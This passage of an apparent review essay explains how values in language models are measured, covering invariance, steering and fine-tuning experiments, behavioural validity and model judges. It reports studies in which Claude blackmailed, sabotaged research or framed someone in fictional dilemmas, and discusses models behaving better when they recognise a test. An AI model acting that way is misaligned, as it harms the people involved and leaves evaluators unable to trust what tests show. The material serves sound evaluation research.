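| Metric | Also the loadings λᵢ | Comparing how the construct relates to other things |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts αᵢ | Comparing the groups' averages |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors εᵢ | Treating differences in the spread of answers as differences in the construct |

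Suppose people's ratings of Kirgis's school play scene follow 0.4 + 0.5ξ and a model's follow 0.9 + 0.5ξ, where ξ is the level of care. If both have a care level of 4, people rate the scene 2.4 and the model rates it 2.9. The half-point gap comes entirely from the difference in intercepts, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model has a higher care level.

Unequal loadings cause a different error. If the loading were 0.1 for the model and 0.5 for people, raising the care level by two points would raise the model's rating by only 0.2, compared with 1.0 for people. A large difference in care between two such models would look trivial.

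A questionnaire can pass one level of measurement invariance across human groups and fail the next. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tested a short version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 30 societies. The same five-factor structure fit across the societies, but the loadings differed between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and the others. People in both kinds of society may therefore have the same five moral concerns, even though a one-point difference in scores means something different in each.

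Kirgis's claim that models give care more weight than Americans do compares averages, so it depends on scalar invariance. A study of 21 models is far too small to test for invariance, and adding personas would test only the characters a model plays. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2026) that invariance can also fail between models, because developers train them on different data and to different degrees.

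### Tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human questionnaire to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. Questionnaire developers choose and calibrate items using answers from a particular human population, so the scoring may not suit models. The construct may not suit them either, since psychologists derived it from people with bodies and social lives.

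Another objection is that comparisons with human averages are too easy to pass. On a personality test scored from 1 to 5, a model might answer 4 to everything. If half the items are reverse-scored, those answers count as 2, and the average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would seem to have an ordinary human personality. Any deviation from the human averages could be explained as a different personality, so no result would count against the claim that the model has one.

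Sühr and colleagues propose instead to find out how models differ in behaviour, define constructs that describe those differences, and validate new tests on models. Their argument is strong against treating a model's MFQ score as if it came from a person, but weaker against using human concepts at all, and they accept that some constructs may apply to both people and models. Freiesleben prefers to start from human networks, because users will understand a word such as "morality" in its human sense whatever the test's developers intended.

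A model's values could also be real and lasting without following the human pattern of correlations. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five factors for models: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Risk-taking correlated at .60 with self-direction and .58 with stimulation, but at −.78 with security and −.72 with conformity. This is close to one of the main oppositions in Schwartz's circle. Rationality did not correlate as high as .50 with any of Schwartz's values, which the paper treats as a difference between models and people. This could also be because Schwartz's list covers goals rather than styles of thinking.

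Researchers could excuse any failed prediction by saying that models' values have a different structure from the one the theory predicts. They can prevent this by deriving the structure from some model families and stating in advance which correlations should appear in the others. They should also be ready to rename what they measure. If "care" scores rose with "power" scores across models and were unrelated to whether models warned users about ruinous plans, the pattern might be stable and even useful, but calling it care would be misleading.

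## Changing a value on purpose and seeing whether the score follows

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a measure of a value as valid only if differences in the value cause differences in the scores. A correlation across models cannot show that causal effect.

Psychologists can rarely test for such an effect directly in people, because they cannot make a random half of their participants care more about fairness without changing anything else about them. Researchers can come close to this with language models by changing one copy of a model and keeping another as a control. They can then try a smaller change, the opposite change or a meaningless one.

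The definition leaves open how strong the causal link has to be. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) shows that both extremes fail and concludes that the necessary strength depends on the purpose. If any influence is enough, a survey of leisure travel is a valid measure of intelligence wherever intelligence slightly raises income and income pays for travel. If only the attribute may influence the scores, hardly any test in the social sciences is valid. An experiment on a model should therefore report how far the score moves when the value changes and how far it moves when something else changes.

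### Two patterns to tell apart

There are three common ways to change a model. A prompt can tell it what to value. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, changes the network itself. Steering leaves the network alone but adds a fixed pattern, called a direction, to its internal activity while it processes text. Whichever method researchers use, they need more than the score they are trying to move:

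| What to measure | If the value changed | If only the test answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The test of the targeted value | Moves | Moves |
| A second method that never mentions values | Moves the same way | Hardly moves |
| Tests of other values | Related values shift as predicted, the rest stay put | No shift, or everything shifts together |
| General ability | Steady | Steady, unless the change damaged the model |
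| Behaviour in tasks where the value has a cost | Moves the same way | Hardly moves |

Suppose the housing charity fine-tunes one copy of its model on questionnaire answers that favour honesty, and a control copy on the model's original answers to the same questions. On new questions, scored from 1 to 6, the first copy averages 5.2 and the control 4.3. Each copy then answers 200 letters from tenants whose appeals are bound to fail. If the first copy tells tenants this in 80 per cent of its replies and the control in 58 per cent, the difference is 22 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 13 to 31. With the same questionnaire scores, the first copy might instead tell them in only 60 per cent of its replies, which would make the difference 2 points, with an interval from about −8 to 12.

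The effects on other values are harder to predict. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on examples of a particular value also made related values more prominent, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on each value also made the models more sycophantic. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity while it applies values predicts such side effects better than written descriptions of the values do. An unexpected shift could therefore mean that the model links values differently than people do, rather than that the intervention missed its target.

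### Telling a model what to value

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, gave seven models ten prompts, one for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each prompt told the model to imagine being a person for whom that value is very important, and then described the value. With the best-performing mix of prompted and unprompted answers, the models' maps of the ten values matched the human map at .77 to .88, where 1 is perfect. As with the value anchors of Rozen and colleagues, a model that knows the theory could produce this result.

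The researchers also tested whether the models' values related to behaviour as they do in people. They correlated each value with each behaviour and compared the pattern with that found in human studies. The patterns correlated at .46 to .68 on average, depending on the model. Agreement was highest for a charity game (.78) and everyday behaviour (.73), and lowest for helpfulness towards others (.39).

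Most of these "behaviours" are questionnaire answers, such as how often the respondent did something in the past year. The charity game comes closest to a real choice. The player either keeps 15 shekels or gives them to a partner. If the player gives, a good cause receives another 15. But the models had no money to lose, and the human figures come from only 46 students.

The prompts also contain some of the answers. The benevolence prompt mentions being "helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal, and responsible", which makes a questionnaire about helping people easy to fill in. When the researchers gave only a value's name, the expected oppositions between values appeared less consistently. The descriptions may have helped by explaining the values better or by supplying the answers.

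Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave models two personas, one that put care and fairness first and one that put loyalty, authority and tradition first. In the three models that passed an attention check, switching personas shifted scores on the two groups of foundations by a combined 20 to 33 points out of a possible 60. Each persona nearly states the priorities the questionnaire covers, so this mostly shows that the models follow instructions.

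A third persona, an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent, changed how Qwen3-8B read the answer scale. With the scale reversed, the model had about a 30 per cent chance of passing the attention check without the persona and about a 98 per cent chance with it. Comparing its reversed-scale scores with and without the persona would therefore mix a change in moral profile with a change in attention.

### Steering from the inside

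*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* applies steering to 14 models. For each foundation, such as care, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity while it read scenes about that foundation, then subtracted the average for scenes about breaches of social convention. They added the resulting direction to the model's activity, or subtracted it, at up to a fifth of the activity's usual strength. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the matching score on a revised MFQ rose and fell roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. The effects varied in size, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the care score changed nearly six times as steeply as the authority score.

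The figure of 68 is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers chose which layer to count after seeing the results. A network processes text in successive layers, and they tested all of them. For each foundation, they kept the layer with the steepest response among those where the score moved the right way in a nearly straight line. A small push in almost any direction changes a score roughly in proportion, so with dozens of layers to choose from, some will move it the right way by chance. Putting random directions through the same selection would show how many successes to expect from chance alone.

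Steering seemed to do little damage to the models' general ability. Within the main range of steering strengths, accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. However, one model scored only 26 per cent before steering, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the test could hardly detect any damage to that model.

A second questionnaire, the 21-item PVQ, provides better evidence. The researchers steered the models from authority towards care, using the layer they had chosen with the MFQ, and checked six PVQ scores. Universalism, for example, should rise and conformity should fall. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76 per cent), compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. All six scores moved as predicted in eight models, and none did in one model. The cases are not independent, because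 two of the six scores combine several values, including the other four. Political self-placement shifted as predicted in only four of the 14 models.

This is some evidence that the directions affect more than one set of questions. But both questionnaires ask for ratings, which the researchers read from the probabilities of the rating options. They did not comprehensively measure side effects such as changes in refusals, bias or toxicity.

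Andersen and Dichas had much less success with steering. They built each direction from a single pair of sentences and always added it at the fifteenth layer. Pushing Gemma 4 towards loyalty raised its loyalty score by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. These three scores are also correlated in the Norwegian sample, so a joint rise could be genuine. But pushing the model towards betrayal also raised loyalty, by 1.0. Under both pushes, two Qwen3 models gave almost the same score on all five foundations.

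Steering Gemma towards betrayal also brought its scores closer to the average Norwegian profile. The distance fell from 5.4 to 1.9 because steering had drawn the model's five scores closer together. A researcher who checked only the similarity to people would have counted this as a success. The study used one pair of sentences per direction and did not search for a better layer, so it gives little evidence of what steering can achieve at its best.

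In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) make the comparison with behaviour that these studies lack, though for risk-taking rather than a moral value. They steered four open models while the models filled in two questionnaires, and again while the models played two games. In one game the model could turn over more cards, and in the other it could pump up a balloon further, each time at the risk of losing its winnings. They counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded the effects of steering in random directions.

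| Source of the direction | Effect on questionnaires | Effect on games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or of broad personality types | Clear in 31 of 40 tests | Clear in 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | Typically no larger than for random directions | Clear in 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | Clear in 24 of 32 | Clear in 11 of 16 |

The first row matches the pattern for a change in test answers alone, and stronger steering did not alter it. The instructions seem to have changed both test answers and play in the games, but they kept only 32 per cent of their effect on the games once the researchers removed surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. The directions from the model's own choices kept only 7 per cent of their effect when the model played the other game, so they did not represent a general appetite for risk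 either. By combining two directions, the researchers could make a model describe itself as more daring while it played more cautiously. The results may differ for care or fairness, but a questionnaire score that follows steering is not enough to show that behaviour has changed.

### Training the answers or the tendency

Fine-tuning is closer to creating a lasting value, because its effects remain without a special prompt. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained copies of three models to give the lowest rating to every statement about one of Schwartz's values and their usual ratings to the rest. A control copy learned only the usual ratings. The copies then judged Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a writer who had recently got out of debt refused to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives security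 less weight should blame the writer more.

Of the seven values with enough posts for a main analysis, five showed the predicted shift in verdicts in all three models. For power, the shift was clear in only one model, and for conformity in none, although the conformity ratings had changed. The scoring may overstate the method's success, because it gives the expected verdict 1 point, the opposite verdict −1 and a neutral verdict 0.5. An evenly split model that became more neutral would therefore gain points without favouring either side. The verdicts are also judgements of other people's conduct, so they are a second method of measuring values rather than a test of the model's own behaviour.

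Scores on a test that observes a model's actions can also improve without a wider change in behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe attempts at Anthropic to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas, which cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples with more explicit ethical reasoning cut it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these to about 1 per cent. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

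In another set of training examples, Claude advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples matched the best result, which had taken 85 million tokens, and the resulting model did better on an audit. This is much closer to the pattern expected from a real change in values, because the training examples didn't resemble either test.

The content of the advice examples evidently mattered, as well as their difference from the test. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, barely below where it started.

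### Moving the word without the value

Steering a model towards "fairness" might raise its score on a fairness questionnaire only because the model now favours anything associated with the word. Larroulet Philippi describes a similar problem with a depression scale that includes questions about sleep. A sleeping pill could cause the score to improve without affecting the depression the scale is meant to measure.

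Steering a model along a fairness direction might change its questionnaire score only because the direction is associated with the word "fairness", and a bigger effect on the same questionnaire would not rule this out. Researchers can check by building a second direction from sentences that use the word without raising any question of fair treatment, such as sentences about its spelling. If this direction moves the score just as far, the word probably explains the effect. Researchers can also remove the word from the test, for example by asking the model for a Christmas rota for six nurses without mentioning fairness. If the steered model shares out the unpopular shifts more evenly than a control does, an association with the word is a much weaker explanation.

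The timing of steering also matters. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines a small Llama model's ratings of itself. Steering during the conversation before the question hardly changed most ratings, while steering from the question onwards produced 68 to 104 per cent of the full effect. This suggests that steering can act mainly on how a model answers, although the ratings were not of moral values. A researcher who steers throughout a questionnaire should therefore also test steering that stops before the first question.

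A test that passes all these checks may still rank models wrongly. If Ada gains 5 kg and steps on the scale with her suitcase again, the reading rises from 80 to 85 kg. The scale registers the change correctly but still wrongly shows her as heavier than Ben, who weighs 72 kg. Similarly, a care questionnaire could respond to a deliberate change in care even if most of the ordinary differences between models' scores come from how they use the rating scale. An experiment on one model cannot rule this out, so claiming that one model cares more than another still requires comparing traits and methods across models.

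## Checking scores against behaviour

Behavioural validity is evidence that scores predict what a model does in tasks resembling its use. Some papers call it ecological or predictive validity. For example, a charity that picks a model for its honesty score wants to know what the model will write to tenants. To test behavioural validity, a researcher chooses a behaviour that the scores should predict, called the criterion, and usually correlates the scores with it across models.

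### Choosing a criterion

The criterion has to fit the claim made about the scores. If the claim is that honesty scores show which model will tell tenants unwelcome truths, the letters about hopeless appeals are a suitable criterion. A count of factual errors would be unsuitable because an honest model can be mistaken.

The test and the criterion should also be about equally general, which psychologists call the correspondence principle. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing* (2025) illustrates it with a study of how people responded to a case of workplace discrimination over hair. Their implicit attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted their responses better than their general attitudes to Black people did. A broad honesty score therefore needs a criterion that covers many kinds of letter.

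Researchers also need to know how reliable the criterion is. Suppose 25 models each write 40 letters about hopeless appeals, and the researcher randomly splits each model's letters into two halves and scores them separately. If the models' honesty rates in the two halves correlate at .45, the reliability of all 40 letters is 2 × .45 / (1 + .45) = .62. Even a perfect test of honesty would correlate with the letters at only about √.62, or .79. Without such an estimate, a correlation near zero could mean that the test is bad or that the criterion is mostly noise.

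Finally, the criterion should differ from the test in format and scoring, so that the two cannot agree merely because they share a method.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jana Jung and colleagues gave 17 models three human questionnaires and a matching task for each.

| Questionnaire | Task | What counts as a high score on the task |
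|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women | Words that fit gender stereotypes |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to people moving to large US cities | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users than for Black users |
| MFQ | Advise people on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work | Advice that favours the moral foundation in question |

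The researchers rate the questionnaires' reliability as moderate. On the MFQ, models kept an average of 63 per cent of their answers when the items were reworded, 58 per cent when the answer options were reversed, and 88 per cent when the prompt ended with a question mark instead of a colon. The researchers accept the 63 per cent figure because 144 Americans also changed some answers after the rewording, and most models were about as consistent as the Americans. Reversing the options should change almost nothing, but Gemma 3 1B changed every answer on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism inventory.

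Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62 per cent of its MFQ answers after the reversal, but only 67 per cent after the punctuation change, so the order of the options may have had little effect on its answers.

The questionnaires correlated with each other as human research predicts. Models with higher racism scores also had higher sexism scores (.47). Models that put more weight on authority scored higher on benevolent sexism (.43), the belief that women are pure and need men's protection. Models that put more weight on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37), the view that women try to control men. With only 17 models, however, the 95 per cent intervals around all three correlations include zero (for .47, the interval is about −.01 to .78). A tendency to give approved answers could also produce this pattern, because it would raise fairness scores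 and lower racism and sexism scores.

Sixteen of the seventeen models completed the behavioural tasks; Centaur did not follow the instructions well enough. For sexism and racism, questionnaire scores correlated negatively with behaviour, so models that seemed less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the task. For all five moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

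The paper's appendix gives each model's advice scores. Each score is the share of dilemmas in which the model's advice favoured the foundation. The last column below gives reliability, estimated from how much the scores varied over five runs.

| Foundation | Lowest model | Highest model | Average | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .44 | .64 | .56 | .89 |
| Fairness | .59 | .71 | .65 | .75 |
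| Loyalty | .32 | .46 | .37 | .74 |
| Authority | .23 | .34 | .28 | .85 |
| Purity | .39 | .57 | .51 | .81 |

For care, for example, the variance between models' scores is about .0030. With scores averaged over five runs, chance differences between runs account for about .0003 of that, so the reliability is .0027 / .0030, or about .89. Random variation between runs is therefore a poor explanation for the weak correlations. But these estimates apply only to this set of dilemmas, and another set might rank the models differently. The reliability for purity also depends heavily on one very small model, Gemma 3 1B, and falls to about .64 without it.

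The averages don't show that models favour fairness over authority, because the dilemmas for each value differ. If most of the authority dilemmas involved unreasonable bosses, a model that respects authority would still often advise standing up to them.

Sixteen models are also too few to rule out a useful relation for any single foundation. If the MFQ and the advice correlated at .20, the confidence interval would run from about −.33 to .63. The negative results for sexism and racism are more worrying for anyone who relies on the questionnaires, but the criteria have faults too. The program that scores the reference letters, for example, counts words that begin with "do" as stereotypically male, which would include "document".

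The housing task may partly measure knowledge, because a model that knows little about a city's neighbourhoods cannot steer white users towards the richer ones. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the racism score for behaviour rises steadily with size, from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest, and Gemma 3 1B scores only 0.01. The larger models' advice could still do harm, though, and a buyer would not learn of that risk from the models' low scores on the racism questionnaire.

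### Choosing actions for people on Reddit

*Knowing But Not Doing*, by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, used a much broader set of decisions, drawn from 3,000 Reddit requests for advice on careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote one action for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers divided these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. In a sample of 50 questions, experts asked to pick the action that matched a given value were right 91.3 per cent of the time.

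Ten models answered the questions in the VALACT-15K dataset and completed the 40-item PVQ. So did 55 Americans, of whom 47 passed the attention checks. A respondent's "enacted" score for a value was how often they chose the actions associated with it. Stated and enacted values correlated at .32 for models and .41 for people.

These two figures are too close to show that models have the larger gap. They appear to compare average profiles across ten values, so they don't test whether scores distinguish between models. With only ten values, the interval around .32 would run from about −.39 to .79.

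The researchers suggest that the models' enacted profiles correlated at .99 to 1.00 because training has given the models nearly the same values, but the questions may also be part of the reason. If one of four actions is plainly the best advice, respondents with different values will all choose it.

Here is an invented example with four values. In 90 of 100 questions, one action is clearly sensible, and two models choose it every time. That gives each model 45 choices for benevolence, 27 for security, 13 for achievement and 5 for power. The other ten questions are real conflicts between benevolence and power. The first model always chooses benevolence and the second always chooses power:

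| | Benevolence | Security | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 55 | 27 | 13 | 5 |
| Second model | 45 | 27 | 13 | 15 |

The two profiles correlate at .98, although the models disagree on every question that could reveal a difference in their values.

The human results make this explanation more plausible. People's average choices also correlated at .99 with the models' average choices, although people and models have very different histories. Individual people seemed to differ far more, with correlations between −.79 and .98. But each person answered only about 110 randomly selected questions, while most models answered all 15,000 in five versions of the prompt. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent variety among people is therefore noise that averaging removed from the models' scores. A fairer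 comparison would give each model as few questions as each person and also report results for only the questions on which respondents disagree.

### Advice where people disagree

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did restrict their comparison in this way. They turned 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into requests for advice, each with two possible actions. Ten people chose between the actions in each of 2,262 scenarios. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked her savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred waiting, while Grok 4 advised booking.

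For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers left out scenarios like that one and kept those in which fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed. They also reworded the original statements to describe the advice a model gives, so the self-reports and the scenarios covered the same tendencies. The 25 models wrote their advice in free text and were told to commit to one action.

All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the middle of a rating scale need not correspond to half of the scenarios. A generally cautious adviser could recommend acting quickly in most of them if they happened to make the quick action attractive. The models' self-reports also often failed to predict how they ranked against each other in the scenarios,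 which is stronger evidence. Noise in the advice probably does not explain this failure, because a model's repeated answers agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on average, even where people were evenly divided.

A gap of this kind could mean that models have no stable priorities to report. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) provides evidence against that explanation, though for practical rather than moral choices. Four models, each with and without reasoning, chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on each of four attributes. After every choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

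The researchers fitted a formula to 400 of these problems and tested it on 100 new ones. It multiplies the difference between the options on each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the fitted weights are 1.2 for safety, 0.9 for efficacy, 0.5 for adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment) and 0.3 for durability:

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
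| Safety | High | Medium | 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 |
| Efficacy | Low | High | −2 × 0.9 = −1.8 |
| Adherence | High | Low | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Durability | Medium | Low | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |

The total is 0.7, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)), or about .67, that the model will choose drug A. Safety contributes most to that choice. If the model chooses A but gives adherence as its main reason, that reason does not match its behaviour.

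The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, so the models' priorities were fairly stable. The models named the same attribute as the formula only 61.0 per cent of the time. But the formula picks the attribute that best supports the choice it predicts. When that prediction is wrong, about a fifth of the time, a model that names an attribute favouring its actual choice cannot match the formula. If none of the matches came from those cases, the match rate in the remaining cases would be about 76 per cent. The models may therefore describe their reasons rather better than the overall match rate would indicate, but still imperfectly.

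### Self-reports, human raters and model judges

Perhaps self-reports fail because human questionnaires ask about the wrong things. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. The answers formed five scales, all highly reliable, with alphas of .93 or more. They measure behavioural style and not morality:

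- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution and refusal of ambiguous requests
- boldness: original and opinionated answers
- verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers

The models then replied to 20 ordinary requests, five times each. Three leading language models rated all 2,500 replies on the five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. These are the correlations across models:

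| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

The average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18, so a moderate relation across the five scales is unlikely. Four of the five correlations remained weak after correction for noise in the measures. The clearest failure was on guardedness, which self-reports did not predict even though people rated it more reliably than any other quality and agreed well with the model judges. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average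 model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity is a partial exception (.40), though the interval runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

These results weaken the argument that self-reports fail only because the concepts come from human psychology, but they don't rule out a problem with the item format. Contreras also wrote items that describe a situation and offer four responses. These ranked the models in an order almost unrelated to the ranking from the rating items on the same subjects, with an average correlation of −.07. The behavioural sample is also narrow, with only four requests for each quality.

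In the responsiveness row, self-reports agreed much better with the model judges (.53) than with people (.18), although both groups rated the same behaviour. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked. Judges and self-reports may share a bias, perhaps because similar training shaped how models describe a good assistant and how they recognise one.

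If a single quality produced all three sets of scores without any shared bias, the correlation between self-reports and people's scores should be at least the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed correlation of .18 is lower, but with only 25 models, chance could explain the gap. The difference between .53 and .18 was also only just statistically significant (p = .04) in a single uncorrected test. Shared bias is therefore a plausible explanation that needs testing on more models.

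The usual precautions would not remove a bias that the judges share. No judge rated models from its own developer, and the correlation of .53 did not fall after controls for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Averaging the scores of several judges reduces their separate errors but not the errors they have in common. Only human ratings of at least a sample of the replies can reveal a shared bias.

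The risk probably depends on what the judge has to do. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked their judge only which of two actions a reply recommended, and it agreed with human labels in all 100 cases they checked. That question depends less on taste than rating how "responsive" a reply is. Jung and colleagues also asked their judge whether advice matched a given action, and it agreed with people in 88 of 100 cases. The 16 models' authority scores differ by at most 11 percentage points, so the judge's errors could change the ranking if they were more common for some models than for others.

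### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The sexism inventory item "Women are too easily offended" is much more obviously a test of prejudice than a request for a reference letter. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items can trigger safeguards that stay inactive in subtler tasks. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, likewise report that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still show implicit bias.

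Neither result proves that the models recognised a test, because the tasks differ in other ways too. A better design would change only the signs of testing. The housing charity could take 400 letters from tenants with hopeless appeals and add to a random half a sentence saying that the reply is part of an honesty evaluation. If the model admits the bad news in 75 per cent of the announced tests and 58 per cent of the ordinary letters, the announcement raised the rate of honest replies by an estimated 17 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 to 26.

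If there were no difference, the charity could not conclude that recognising a test is harmless. The model might ignore such announcements, or it might already treat all 400 letters as tests, perhaps because they are unusually tidy. Using real letters, with the spelling mistakes and irrelevant details left in, makes the second possibility less likely.

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual, both on the value measure and in the behavioural task used to check it. The two scores may then agree well and still fail to predict what the model does for users.

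### Watching models in use

Researchers can avoid artificial tasks by studying real conversations, as Anthropic did in a July 2026 study of values in 300,000 of them. They can then see which values come up in ordinary use and how often, including values that no questionnaire covers. Most users are not running a test, so there is less concern that the model will recognise one.

The main weakness of observation is that users choose the topics. Suppose a model shows patience in 20 per cent of conversations about health and 5 per cent of those about programming. If the two topics are equally common, the overall rate is 12.5 per cent. If programming grows to 80 per cent of conversations, the rate falls to 8 per cent, although the model has not changed. Comparing two models is even harder, because people may choose different models for different purposes.

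A model may also repeat a value that the user has just expressed, or follow one that the company requires in its system prompt. Comparing conversations on the same topic helps control for topic, but not for these influences. To separate the model's contribution, a researcher has to send the same requests to several models, or change the user's stated values and keep the rest of the request the same. Observed conversations are still useful for choosing requests, so that these experiments resemble actual use.

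Expressing a value is also different from acting on it. A reply that praises honesty counts as expressing honesty even if the model misleads the user two sentences later, so annotators have to record what the model did as well as the values it mentioned.

### Are behavioural gaps a fair objection?

The link between stated values and behaviour is weak in people too. In VALACT-15K, the correlation was .41 for people, hardly better than the .32 for models. Defenders of questionnaires can point to this, but it doesn't make questionnaires a good guide to models. Questionnaires also do predict some human behaviour. Earlier research cited by Jung and colleagues links sexist attitudes to fewer recommendations of women for managerial jobs. To show that the gap between stated values and behaviour is larger in models than in people, researchers would have to give both the same questionnaire and the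 same task. Of the studies described here, only VALACT-15K did so.

A more serious objection is that one narrow task is a poor criterion for a broad value. The correspondence principle and Haonan Huang's study of yes/no bias both support this. In that study, ratings of particular dilemmas correlated strongly with what the same model wrote about them. Averaging over varied tasks can also produce a higher correlation than single tasks do. If a care test correlates at .20 with each of ten tasks, and the tasks correlate at .20 with each other, the test will correlate at about .38 with their average.

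This objection is strongest against the reference letters and housing recommendations. It is much weaker against thousands of varied scenarios, where self-reports were still poor predictors. Averaging across tasks also cannot produce a positive correlation if the test's correlations with the separate tasks are all zero or negative.

Another reply is that stated values matter in themselves. People ask models for moral opinions, and the answers may influence them, however the model behaves as an agent. This is a good reason to measure what models endorse. Measuring this doesn't require evidence from reference letters or housing advice, but it does require evidence that the model gives the same opinions to users who ask in their own words. The score should also have a name such as "stated care", so that a buyer doesn't mistake it for a prediction of how the model will treat people.

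## A complete audit of tests that make models choose between values

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) concludes from forced choices that large models have coherent value systems that shape their decisions. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents LitmusValues, which ranks 16 values by a model's choices in dilemmas, as an early warning of risky behaviour. To judge either claim, we first need to know how choices between pairs become scores.

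### From pairs to a scale

Suppose the housing charity's model picks honesty over kindness in 73 of 100 letters, and kindness over brevity in 73 of 100. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each option a score θ and predicts

probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

A probability of .73 corresponds to a gap of one point, so brevity can have a score of 0, kindness 1 and honesty 2. Honesty should then beat brevity in 88 of 100 letters. If it does, a single ranking with some noise describes the choices. If brevity wins 60 of the 100 instead, the choices form a cycle and no set of scores can fit them.

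Thurstone's model, from 1927, treats the utility of each option as varying around an average μ with a spread σ:

probability that *x* beats *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal curve. With equal spreads, this model predicts that honesty will win 89 letters instead of 88. Mazeika and colleagues used it with a separate spread for each option, and *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) has since applied their method to educational theory.

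LitmusValues uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and change after every contest. If honesty and kindness both start at 1,000 points and a win can add at most 32, a win for honesty raises it to 1,016 and lowers kindness to 984. A value gains more points for beating a higher-rated value than a lower-rated one, so over many contests the ratings approach a Bradley-Terry scale.

### What a good fit leaves open

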